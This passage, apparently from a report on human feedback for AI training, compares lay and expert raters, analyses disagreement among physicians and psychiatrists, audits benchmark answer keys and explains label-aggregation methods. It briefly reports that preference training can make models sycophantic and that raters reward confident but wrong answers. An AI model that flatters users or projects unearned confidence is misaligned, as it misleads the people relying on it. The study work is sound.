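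The results on programming and physics are the closest to engineering, but none of these results covers structural or mechanical design. We can therefore apply them to a load-bearing wall only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, because a rater can't test a wall design by running it, as a programmer can with a script.

### Comparing lay and expert ratings without an answer key

Fields such as counselling have no answer key, so researchers compare lay raters with trained ones. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Raters then looked for nine behaviours in the answers, which the researchers grouped into three factors: soothing the user, reframing the situation,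 and endorsing the user's account of it.

Endorsing a user's interpretation is risky. Suppose a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner out of contempt. An answer that confirms the contempt may sound just as kind as one that only acknowledges the hurt.

Two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the answers. Ninety-four American adults scored 90 answers, including those 60, with about three people rating each one.

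| Comparison | Measure | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lay rater with another | ICC | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| One expert with the other | Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average with expert average | Weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| AI judges with expert average | Weighted kappa | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |

The experts clearly agreed more than the lay raters on soothing, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the first two rows don't show that the experts were three times as reliable. The different formulas are only a small part of the problem, because quadratic-weighted kappa and this form of ICC are usually close when two people score the same items. The larger problem is that the raters and their tasks differed. The expert row describes two particular people from the same programme who scored every answer in their set, while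 the lay row describes a typical member of a group of 94, each of whom scored three answers to a single post. With that many people, differences between lenient and harsh raters can lower the ICC more. The lay raters also used a simplified scoring guide, and their set of answers was larger, which matters because both statistics depend on how much the answers in a set vary.

Individual lay raters were erratic, but the average of about three of them agreed moderately with the experts on soothing and reframing (third row). On endorsement, it is also unfair to compare the lay average's agreement with the experts (0.41) to the experts' agreement with each other (0.40), because the first figure compares averages, which are less noisy than the individual scores compared in the second. The experts' 0.40 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

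It is fairer to compare the lay raters with other judges measured against the same expert average. Two AI models reached 0.63 and 0.65 on endorsement, so the answers contained more evidence of endorsement than the lay raters picked up.

Chi and colleagues also counted how often lay raters missed endorsements. Of the 30 cases where both experts marked a specific form of endorsement as present, a majority vote of lay raters caught 18, or 60% (plausible range 42% to 75%). These raters had been told to look for endorsement, unlike raters who simply pick the better answer. Their helpfulness scores differed little between the friend's answers (2.87 out of 4) and the therapist's (2.78), although in the full set of about 9,000 answers the friend endorsed users' accounts more and reframed them less. Missing an endorsement doesn't necessarily mean approving a wrong answer, because sometimes the user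 has been badly treated and agreeing is appropriate.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar gap for human-written supportive messages. Three experts and a larger group of crowdworkers rated 200 conversations on 21 questions from four scoring schemes. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. (The paper's discussion gives the crowd-expert figure as 0.20, but its question-by-question results produce 0.33.) The crowd's average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions.

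Inflation alone wouldn't change which of two messages a rater prefers, but it lowers weighted kappa, so 0.33 probably understates how well the crowd could rank messages.

But some of the crowd's mistakes went beyond generosity and could reverse a preference. In 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker reported that the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts contradicted each other in this way. In one conversation the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as everyone's. One crowdworker agreed, but the other three took it as validation, encouragement to say more and a sign of understanding.

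In both studies, raters scored messages on set criteria, so it is unclear whether the gap would persist if they chose the better of two. Jha compared the majority choices of crowdworkers and experts in the MultiPref data, grouping pairs by the difference in overall quality between the two models. The groups' majority choices differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from models far apart in quality. Disagreement within each group inflates both figures, so their similarity is more informative than their size. If the groups differed only on close calls, the second figure should have been much lower, so they probably base their choices on different things.

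### What raters go by instead

Raters who can't check the content of an answer can still go by its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by adding hidden instructions to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. These instructions told models to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

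| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, per crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, per the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

By the researchers' count, authoritative answers were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain a factual error, but crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. These figures exclude answers in which the model refused the request. The cautious answers were less likely to contain an error partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language hardly affected how often crowdworkers reported errors.

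The researchers were not specialists in sloe gin or kitchen appliances, so this gap reflects effort at least as much as expertise. They told the crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The crowdworkers earned 60 pence per pair of answers and typically made more than £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair. GPQA's non-experts had ten times as long per question and still did poorly. A confident tone may well influence raters more on specialist questions, where checking takes longer, though Hosking and colleagues didn't test any.

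Asking raters separately about accuracy does not fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as more likely to contain factual errors and contradict itself, though it should have been no worse than usual on either count. The bad first impression seems to have affected their judgments of the facts. A good first impression, such as the one answer A makes in the methotrexate example, could plausibly affect them too.

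Even when raters notice an error, they may give it little weight. A second group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of answers by their own criteria. Refusals to answer lowered these scores the most, and factual errors lowered them far less. The smaller effect of factual errors may be partly due to the first group having missed so many of them, which would weaken any statistical link between errors and scores.

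Raters also tend to favor answers that are longer or seem thorough. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. Seven of the 12 programmers in Kabir's study said they had missed an error because ChatGPT's solutions were thorough and readable and its explanations sounded logical. One said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". ChatGPT's answers in that study were about 25% longer than the human ones. The size of the effect is unclear because longer answers often contain more useful material and neither study varied length on its own. Length can't explain Shekar's results, because the low-accuracy AI answers were on average slightly shorter than the doctors'. Participants found those AI answers easier to understand, which may explain the results.

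An answer's stated source can also affect how people rate it. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help. The doctor label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers but not in low-accuracy ones, which is another hint that lay readers noticed some difference between the two. The label had little effect on most other scales, and preference datasets usually hide the source anyway.

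The effect of an answer agreeing with the rater's own view is harder to study because researchers need to know what the rater believed beforehand. Sharma and colleagues (2023), cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that training models on preferences can sacrifice truth for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Chi and colleagues' lay raters missed much of the endorsement in their study, but they were reading answers to strangers, so they weren't the ones being flattered. A user rating an answer to their own question has a reason to prefer the answer "every morning" if they already believe that arthritis tablets go with breakfast, and they see no need to look it up.

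Each of these cues has some value. Among people, a hesitant answer often comes from someone who doesn't know. But a model can write in any tone on request, whatever the quality of the content, and in Hosking's experiment confidence was misleading.

### What lay raters judge well

Lay judgments are much more reliable when the rater can find the answer in the text. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of methods for measuring agreement, concludes that combined labels from non-experts can be highly reliable for general tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, but that legal texts and other knowledge-intensive material often need experts. In *Why They Link* (2026), non-experts and experts labelled the reasons people put links in social media posts, which most social media users know enough to judge, and their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79.

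The same contrast appears within Kumar's results. Crowdworkers agreed well with the experts on whether a message expressed warmth or concern (kappa 0.70), better than pairs of experts agreed with each other (0.35 to 0.56). On whether a response was relevant, crowdworkers reached 0.56 and expert pairs 0.44 to 0.58. Crowdworkers did worst on whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions (0.12) or used paraphrase to show understanding (0.14), which take more interpretation or training in what to look for. Chi's lay raters caught 86% of the soothing that both experts saw, but they often reported soothing where the experts saw none.

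For some questions, such as whether a message comforts people, the recipient's report is more direct evidence than an expert's score. One of Kumar's datasets included ratings from the people who had asked for support, on how understood, validated or cared for they felt. Crowdworkers came closer to those ratings than experts did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and recipients may both have been generous, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that crowdworkers had insight.

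Clarity to a patient is a similar case. A pharmacist who knows the correct dose may still be a poor judge of whether a worried patient will understand the rest of the leaflet. Lay readers can judge this better, and Shekar's participants found the AI's answers clearer than the doctors'. But they reported only feeling that they understood, and they felt this almost as strongly about the low-accuracy answers as about the high-accuracy ones. A developer could learn more about whether readers understand an answer by asking them on which days they would take the tablets.

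## How reliable are experts in their own field?

Researchers who test lay raters usually treat expert judgments as the standard, even though experts in the same field disagree with each other and sometimes write wrong answers. Whether an expert's label can serve as a gold label depends on how often experts disagree or make mistakes, and why.

### Physicians grading health answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models answer health questions. Physicians wrote its criteria and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. A criterion might be, for example, that an answer tells someone with chest pain to get urgent care. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met, so the marks are rubric ratings rather than preference judgments.

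OpenAI also published 60,896 marks from 186 physicians, who judged answers against 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where each case is one answer judged against one criterion.

Pairs of physicians agreed on about 78% of cases, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 65%. This gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.37. OpenAI reported lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though "met" is far more common.

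Such figures are not unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on atypia, a borderline finding. In trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28.

To find the source of the disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each mark as the sum of an average, adjustments for the physician and the criterion, and a remainder. The physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so physicians differed little in overall leniency. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the remainder for 81.8%. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

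The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and cases where they agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, because the model has no term for the individual case. The published totals allow a rough correction. For a yes-or-no mark, the variation within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variation is 0.18. Disagreement about the same case thus makes up about 61% of all variation, so more than a quarter of the 81.8% reflects agreement.

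Very little in the data predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. The criterion explains 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. A predictor using features such as answer length and wording did slightly better than chance, and one using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions into those that left out relevant context, those that involved real medical uncertainty and those that did neither.

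| Type of question | Cases on which physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split, so they are 0.39 at 28.0% and 0.15 at 13.2%, a ratio of about 2.55. The result for medical uncertainty is not very surprising, because two physicians can both know that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled and agree that an answer should say so. But if the patient's age is missing, each physician has to assume one, and they may assume different ages.

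However, the comparison involves different questions, so it can't prove that supplying the missing facts would make physicians agree more. The sorting also explains only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so even if the effect is causal, most disagreement has some other source.

Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree on those in between. The evidence is stronger for good answers. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the answer had a pass rate above 94%. They disagreed on 38.5% of cases where it was below 50%, but that group combines mediocre answers with terrible ones. Part of the pattern is automatic because the pass rate and the disagreement are calculated from the same marks.

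In this data, 94.1% of cases have grades from exactly two physicians, so a typical disagreement is one against one, with no majority and no sign of who is right. The data also doesn't include physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the cases each physician had graded, using specialty labels that an AI model had assigned. They found no benefit from grading within one's specialty, but on average only 42% of a physician's cases fell in the inferred specialty. The inferred specialty is therefore a weak proxy, and the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

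### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Individual experts differed much more in a mental health study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with varying symptoms and had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 respond to each. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. They had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

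| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
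| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every single-rater ICC is below 0.40, which Jafari and colleagues class as poor, following a common guideline. Part of the reason may be that the four models are all capable and write responses of similar quality, which lowers the ICC.

"Boundaries" covers how clearly a response states the AI's limits. An alpha of −0.203 means that the psychiatrists' scores for the same response were further apart than scores drawn at random from the whole set. Jafari and colleagues conclude that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a negative alpha doesn't require this. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, they never contradict each other about which response is better. Alpha is still −1, because their scores always differ, while two scores drawn at random match half the time.

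When rating boundaries, the psychiatrist whom the study calls Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A rated 4, but C also gave a 2 to 92% of all responses. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so overall the three psychiatrists had a faint tendency to favour the same responses.

In interviews after the ratings, C said a response earned a high mark for boundaries only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The psychiatrists' broader priorities also differed. A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B asked whether the response would lead the person to seek help, and C put the most weight on cultural context. Jafari and colleagues see these as three coherent clinical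 outlooks and argue that more training or discussion could remove the differences only by making someone abandon a defensible position.

The ratings are strong evidence that these three people applied different standards consistently, but weaker evidence that clinical outlook was the reason. Only one rater held each outlook, so nobody can separate its effect from that person's general strictness or reading of the instructions. The researchers also used the interviews to explain patterns they had already found, and people asked to account for their past choices may give tidier reasons than they had at the time.

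A better question might reduce the disagreement about boundaries. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They would still disagree about how much the reminder that it comes from an AI matters, which is a question of values, but their scores would no longer mix that judgment with whether the response includes the reminder.

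The harm scales are also inconsistent, because 5 is the best score on every factor in the methods section, but a higher harm score means more harm in the results. C's average scores for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of the three. Jafari and colleagues cite these scores as proof that C had a consistent outlook and saw the responses as both inadequate and dangerous. But if 5 means best, C found the responses the least harmful, and that part of the argument fails.

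The psychiatrists seem to have disagreed more about dangerous situations, though perhaps only slightly. Their scores deviated from each other by an average of 0.598 points on responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 on those that might support self-harm, and 0.602 on those that might reinforce hallucinations. ADHD had the lowest figure, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). The abstract states that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but the figure for hallucinations was marginally higher than either.

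Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. That seems right, because a panel of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can show that stable differences of this size occur but not how common they are.

### Does disagreement follow the rater or the case?

The two studies seem to conflict. Knowing which physician marked a HealthBench answer hardly helps predict the mark, but anyone could predict most of C's scores for boundaries without reading the responses.

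Some of the conflict is only a matter of terms. Both studies report an ICC, but HealthBench's 2.4% is the share of variation due to the physician, so a low value is good. The psychiatrists' 0.087 is the share due to the response, so a low value is bad. (Borgohain and Mariathas themselves set their 2.4% beside a clinician-agreement ICC of 0.43 from another study, although the two measure different things.)

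More importantly, the 2.4% measures only how lenient each physician is overall. If one physician is strict about drug doses and relaxed about referrals, and another is the reverse, the differences can cancel out so that both mark the same share of criteria as met. The physician's share of the variation would then be zero, even though every disagreement comes from a stable difference between the two.

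Borgohain and Mariathas report among their limitations that they tried adding a term for how each physician applies each criterion. The term accounted for half of the 15.8% of variation previously attributed to the criterion, or about 8% of all variation. Adding the 2.4% gives about 10%, so these two kinds of stable difference would account for roughly a sixth of the disagreement between physicians. The psychiatrists' differences also depended partly on the factor they were rating. Psychiatrist A scored responses 0.55 points higher than Psychiatrist C on average, but 1.69 points higher on boundaries and 1.24 on empathy.

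Even the remaining five-sixths may not be random. A physician who is unusually cautious about suicide will mark those cases differently from colleagues every time, and that difference falls in the remainder. But the remainder also includes lapses of attention and changes of mind. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. If physicians grading AI answers are that inconsistent, much of their disagreement does not come from differences in outlook.

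The tasks also differ, because broad five-point scales leave more room for personal standards than yes-or-no criteria do. And one unusual rater can dominate the results in a group of three but hardly affects them in a pool of 186.

A single study could settle most of this. Several dozen experts would grade the same few hundred answers twice, some weeks apart. Differences that persisted across both rounds would reflect stable differences between experts, either in general or on particular criteria and cases, and the rest would be noise. Asking experts to describe their outlook before they start, as Jafari and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would show whether it predicts their scores. The researchers could also give the missing context to a random half of the experts to test its effect. Neither HealthBench nor the study of psychiatrists can show which differences persist, because no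 expert in either one graded the same case twice.

### Experts comparing finished work

Experts in fields other than medicine also disagree about AI outputs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, including industrial engineering and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. One manufacturing task is to redesign a workspace from detailed drawings, taking visibility and walking distances into account.

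Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels to show which was which. These are true preference judgments, and unusually careful ones. A comparison took more than an hour on average, against less than three minutes for the crowdworkers in Hosking's study. (The blinding was imperfect, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

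Experts scored 70.8% for agreement with each other, with full credit for matching verdicts, half credit when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, and none when they picked different winners. Experts choosing among the three verdicts at random would score 56%.

Chance agreement is higher still when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the published cost analysis, beat the professional in only 12.5% of comparisons. If all the other comparisons are counted as losses, chance agreement would be 78%. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts agreed more about weaker models. They attribute this to weaker work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but some of the increase must be due to chance.

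The paper leaves out kappa and alpha on the grounds that its verdicts form an ordered scale, but alpha can handle ordered scales. It also reports agreement by model rather than by occupation, so the 70.8% agreement figure doesn't show whether, for example, engineers agree more than journalists.

In a follow-up, OpenAI asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was in comparisons it had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought the model's work was better than the professional's. The new experts knew that the model had lost, which may have made them less willing to disagree, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher. They called the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

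Taste is more likely than missing information to be the main cause of disagreement here, because experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. They considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Two engineers could agree that two floor plans have correct measurements, yet one might prefer the plan that is easier to read and the other the plan that shortens the walk between machines.

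### Errors in expert answer keys

Audits of the questions experts write give some idea of how often experts are wrong, which agreement between them can't show. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that went through several layers of checking. Specialists wrote the questions, graduate-level reviewers commented on them, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

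FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using its literature-search agent and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The exam's organisers later did their own check and estimated an error rate of about 18%.

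Neither figure is the rate at which experts are wrong in their own field. The organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer, which raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50. If models solve 80% of the other 950, only 190 of those are kept. Nearly all of the 50 are kept too, because a model that answers them correctly doesn't match the official answer. Wrong answers then make up about 50 of 240 questions, or 21%, although the specialists were wrong only 5% of the time.

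Preference data can have a similar problem. A developer who looks for hard cases by keeping only the items on which a model disagrees with the experts will also collect the experts' mistakes.

A larger review by researchers at Alibaba, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected only the formatting or the explanation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Most answers with any kind of fault, though, were wrong.

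For engineering, the review mainly shows that answers are hard to check. Among engineering questions that failed the first check, reviewers confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers and marked most of the rest as uncertain rather than wrong. The team limited its repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought others could reproduce the corrections. The true error rate for engineering is therefore unknown.

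After the revisions, models scored about 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer. The reviewers had used models' attempts at the questions to identify suspicious ones and suggest repairs, so some agreement between models and the new answers was inevitable, and the higher scores are not independent confirmation of the revisions.

One of the corrections is also debatable. The question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by letting a cheaper "draft" model propose the next word, which the main "target" model then accepts or rejects. The target accepts a word with probability

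r = min(1, P_target/P_draft)

where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities that the two models give to that word. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original expert answered that it would be slightly below 1, because graphics processors carry out the two calculations differently and produce tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. They treat the original as a factual error, but an engineer who has measured the rate on real hardware might defend it. The experts could agree on all the facts and still differ over whether the question was about the algorithm or the machine.

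### What disagreement means for a gold label

Experts can disagree because one of them is mistaken, because they lack information, or because they want different things from an answer. With the methotrexate question, a pharmacist might misread "weekly" as "daily". Two pharmacists might disagree about whether 15 mg is safe because the patient didn't mention kidney function and each assumed something different. Even if they agree on every fact, they may disagree about whether a chatbot should state the dose or send the patient back to the pharmacy.

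Developers can't tell from a single set of labels which of these happened. They could find out by showing each expert the relevant evidence, then supplying the missing facts, and recording what changes at each step. The experts should work separately, because Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can produce agreement through group conformity, and a label changed for that reason is no more accurate than the original.

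When an expert makes a mistake, there is a correct label for the developer to find. For example, prescribing guidance specifies how often to take methotrexate. *Humanity's Last Exam* suggests that an expert author and a quick review are not enough to ensure the label is correct, at least for difficult questions. A specialist with time to check the literature is a better safeguard. If the check is inconclusive, marking the label as uncertain, as Zhai and colleagues did, is more honest than guessing.

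If information is missing, the question as written may have no correct answer, and a majority vote only shows which assumption was most common. The developer can either add the kidney results and ask again, or keep the question as it is and treat asking for the results as the correct response.

When experts differ in values, more evidence won't produce a single gold label. As one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." If A gives a response 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, a score that neither thinks it deserves. Jafari and colleagues suggest storing each rating with the outlook behind it instead of averaging. A crisis line could then use the ratings of experts whose outlook suits its callers. This is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who can't know whether the next user will be in danger or just curious, and who has to decide openly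 which standard to apply.

Developers should be careful about attributing a disagreement to values too early, because values often rest on factual beliefs. C's insistence on reminders would make less sense if the reminders did not affect how much people rely on a chatbot, or if they drove away users in distress. Researchers could test both possibilities.

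## Which rater errors does averaging remove?

Since even experts make mistakes, developers often collect several judgments of each pair and combine them. Ghafouri and colleagues say RLHF relies on the unstated assumption that this recovers the true signal. Combining judgments works for random errors, such as clicking the wrong button, because each rater makes them independently. It doesn't correct shared errors, which raters tend to make on the same pairs, because extra raters repeat the mistake.

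### Random errors

Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A, but each label flips with probability ε, whatever the pair. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and the label didn't flip, or if the rater preferred B and it did. The share of labels favouring A is therefore

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 90% and ε is 25%, then q is 70%. The flips reduce A's distance from an even split from 40 points to 20, but A is still ahead. The more popular answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. At one half, the labels are random, and above it, the order reverses.

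Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, so detecting a lead half the size takes four times as many. A flip rate of ε multiplies the number needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that corrects for flipped labels, under simplifying assumptions about the model.

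Random label flips also don't change which answer a reward model ranks higher. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on a single pair of answers, one of which was truly better. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model's predicted preference for the better answer settled near 80%, and with 40% flipped it settled near 60%. The gap between the answers' Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1.4 to 0.4, but the better answer still scores higher.

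A majority vote can remove many random errors before training begins. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

By the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

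### When raters share a misleading cue

Suppose a dataset has two kinds of pairs. On 80% of them, raters can check the content and are right 85% of the time. The other 20% are specialist pairs whose content raters can't check. On these, raters tend to follow the same misleading cue, such as a friendlier tone, and are right 35% of the time. A single rater is therefore right on 75% of all pairs (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 35%).

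| Raters per pair | Right on checkable pairs | Right on specialist pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 35% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 28% | 81% |
| 5 | 97% | 24% | 83% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 6% | 81% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Going from one rater to five raises overall accuracy by eight points but lowers accuracy on specialist pairs by eleven. Overall accuracy peaks at seven to nine raters. Beyond that, almost no errors remain on the checkable pairs, while accuracy on the specialist pairs keeps falling until a very large vote gets every one of them wrong.

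Agreement between raters does not reveal this. Two raters agree on 74.5% of the checkable pairs and 54.5% of the specialist pairs, or 70.5% overall. If we inferred accuracy from the overall agreement rate by assuming independent errors, we would estimate that each rater is 82% accurate instead of 75%.

The 35% is invented, and the result depends on it being below 50%. If raters were right 55% of the time on every specialist pair, a large enough vote would be right on all of those pairs. Real lay raters may well average slightly more than 50%. Shekar's lay readers, for instance, would have sorted about 54% of an even mix of medical answers correctly. But an average of 54% could come from raters who are right 80% of the time on three-fifths of the pairs and 15% of the time on the rest. A large vote would then be right on only 60% of pairs. The accuracy of a large vote depends on the share of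 pairs on which most raters are right, which can't be worked out from an average over all pairs.

### Estimating each rater's error rate

A simple majority gives every rater the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data. The method works as follows:

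1. Guess the correct label for each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's choices with those guesses, and estimate how often the rater gives each label when a particular label is correct. Huang and colleagues use three labels (first answer better, second better, tie), so each rater has a table of nine rates.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible correct label for every pair. Raters with low error rates now count for more.
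4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three raters, with estimated accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, compare outputs A and B. The first picks A and the other two pick B. If A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The method therefore gives A an 80% chance of being right, although B won the vote. When it next updates the raters' accuracies, this pair counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others.

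Dawid–Skene can improve substantially on majority vote, depending on how the raters' errors differ. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which raters missed one class of item more often than the other and two of the twelve raters were adversarial. With three raters per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the labels and majority vote recovered 79.4%. The advantage shrank to about three percentage points in a version without the adversarial raters and the difference between classes.

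The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if raters' errors are independent once we know the correct label. The factor 0.6 × 0.6 treats the two votes for B as separate pieces of evidence. If both raters chose B because it was longer, the method counts the same evidence twice.

Independence also allows the method to work without an answer key. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that, with two possible labels, the votes of three or more informative raters are enough to determine their error rates if their errors are independent given the true label. We also have to assume that raters do better than chance, as when inferring accuracy from agreement. Even then, the repeated updating can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

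In the example with two kinds of pairs, Dawid–Skene gives wrong probabilities, and the votes contain no sign of the error. Suppose three raters judge every pair, and the first and second answers are equally often correct. A model in which the raters err independently and are each right 82% of the time reproduces their pattern of votes exactly. When all three agree, Dawid–Skene assigns a 99% probability that they are right, but they are right 90% of the time.

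With a very large panel, the method can also misclassify an expert as a poor rater. An expert who is right on 95% of pairs of both kinds agrees with the majority on 95% of the checkable pairs but only 5% of the specialist pairs, or 77% overall. A typical lay rater, who is right on only 75% of pairs, agrees with the majority on 81% and so looks more accurate than the expert. *RE-PO* can make the same error.

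Huang and colleagues reduce the weight of pairs on which reliable raters disagree. That would help somewhat here, since the wrong majorities on specialist pairs are narrower (65% to 35%) than the right majorities on other pairs (85% to 15%). But their formula never cuts a pair's weight below half the maximum, so the model would still learn from the wrong labels.

A method called GLAD allows for some pairs being harder than others. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the probability that a rater labels an item correctly is

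1/(1 + exp(−αβ))

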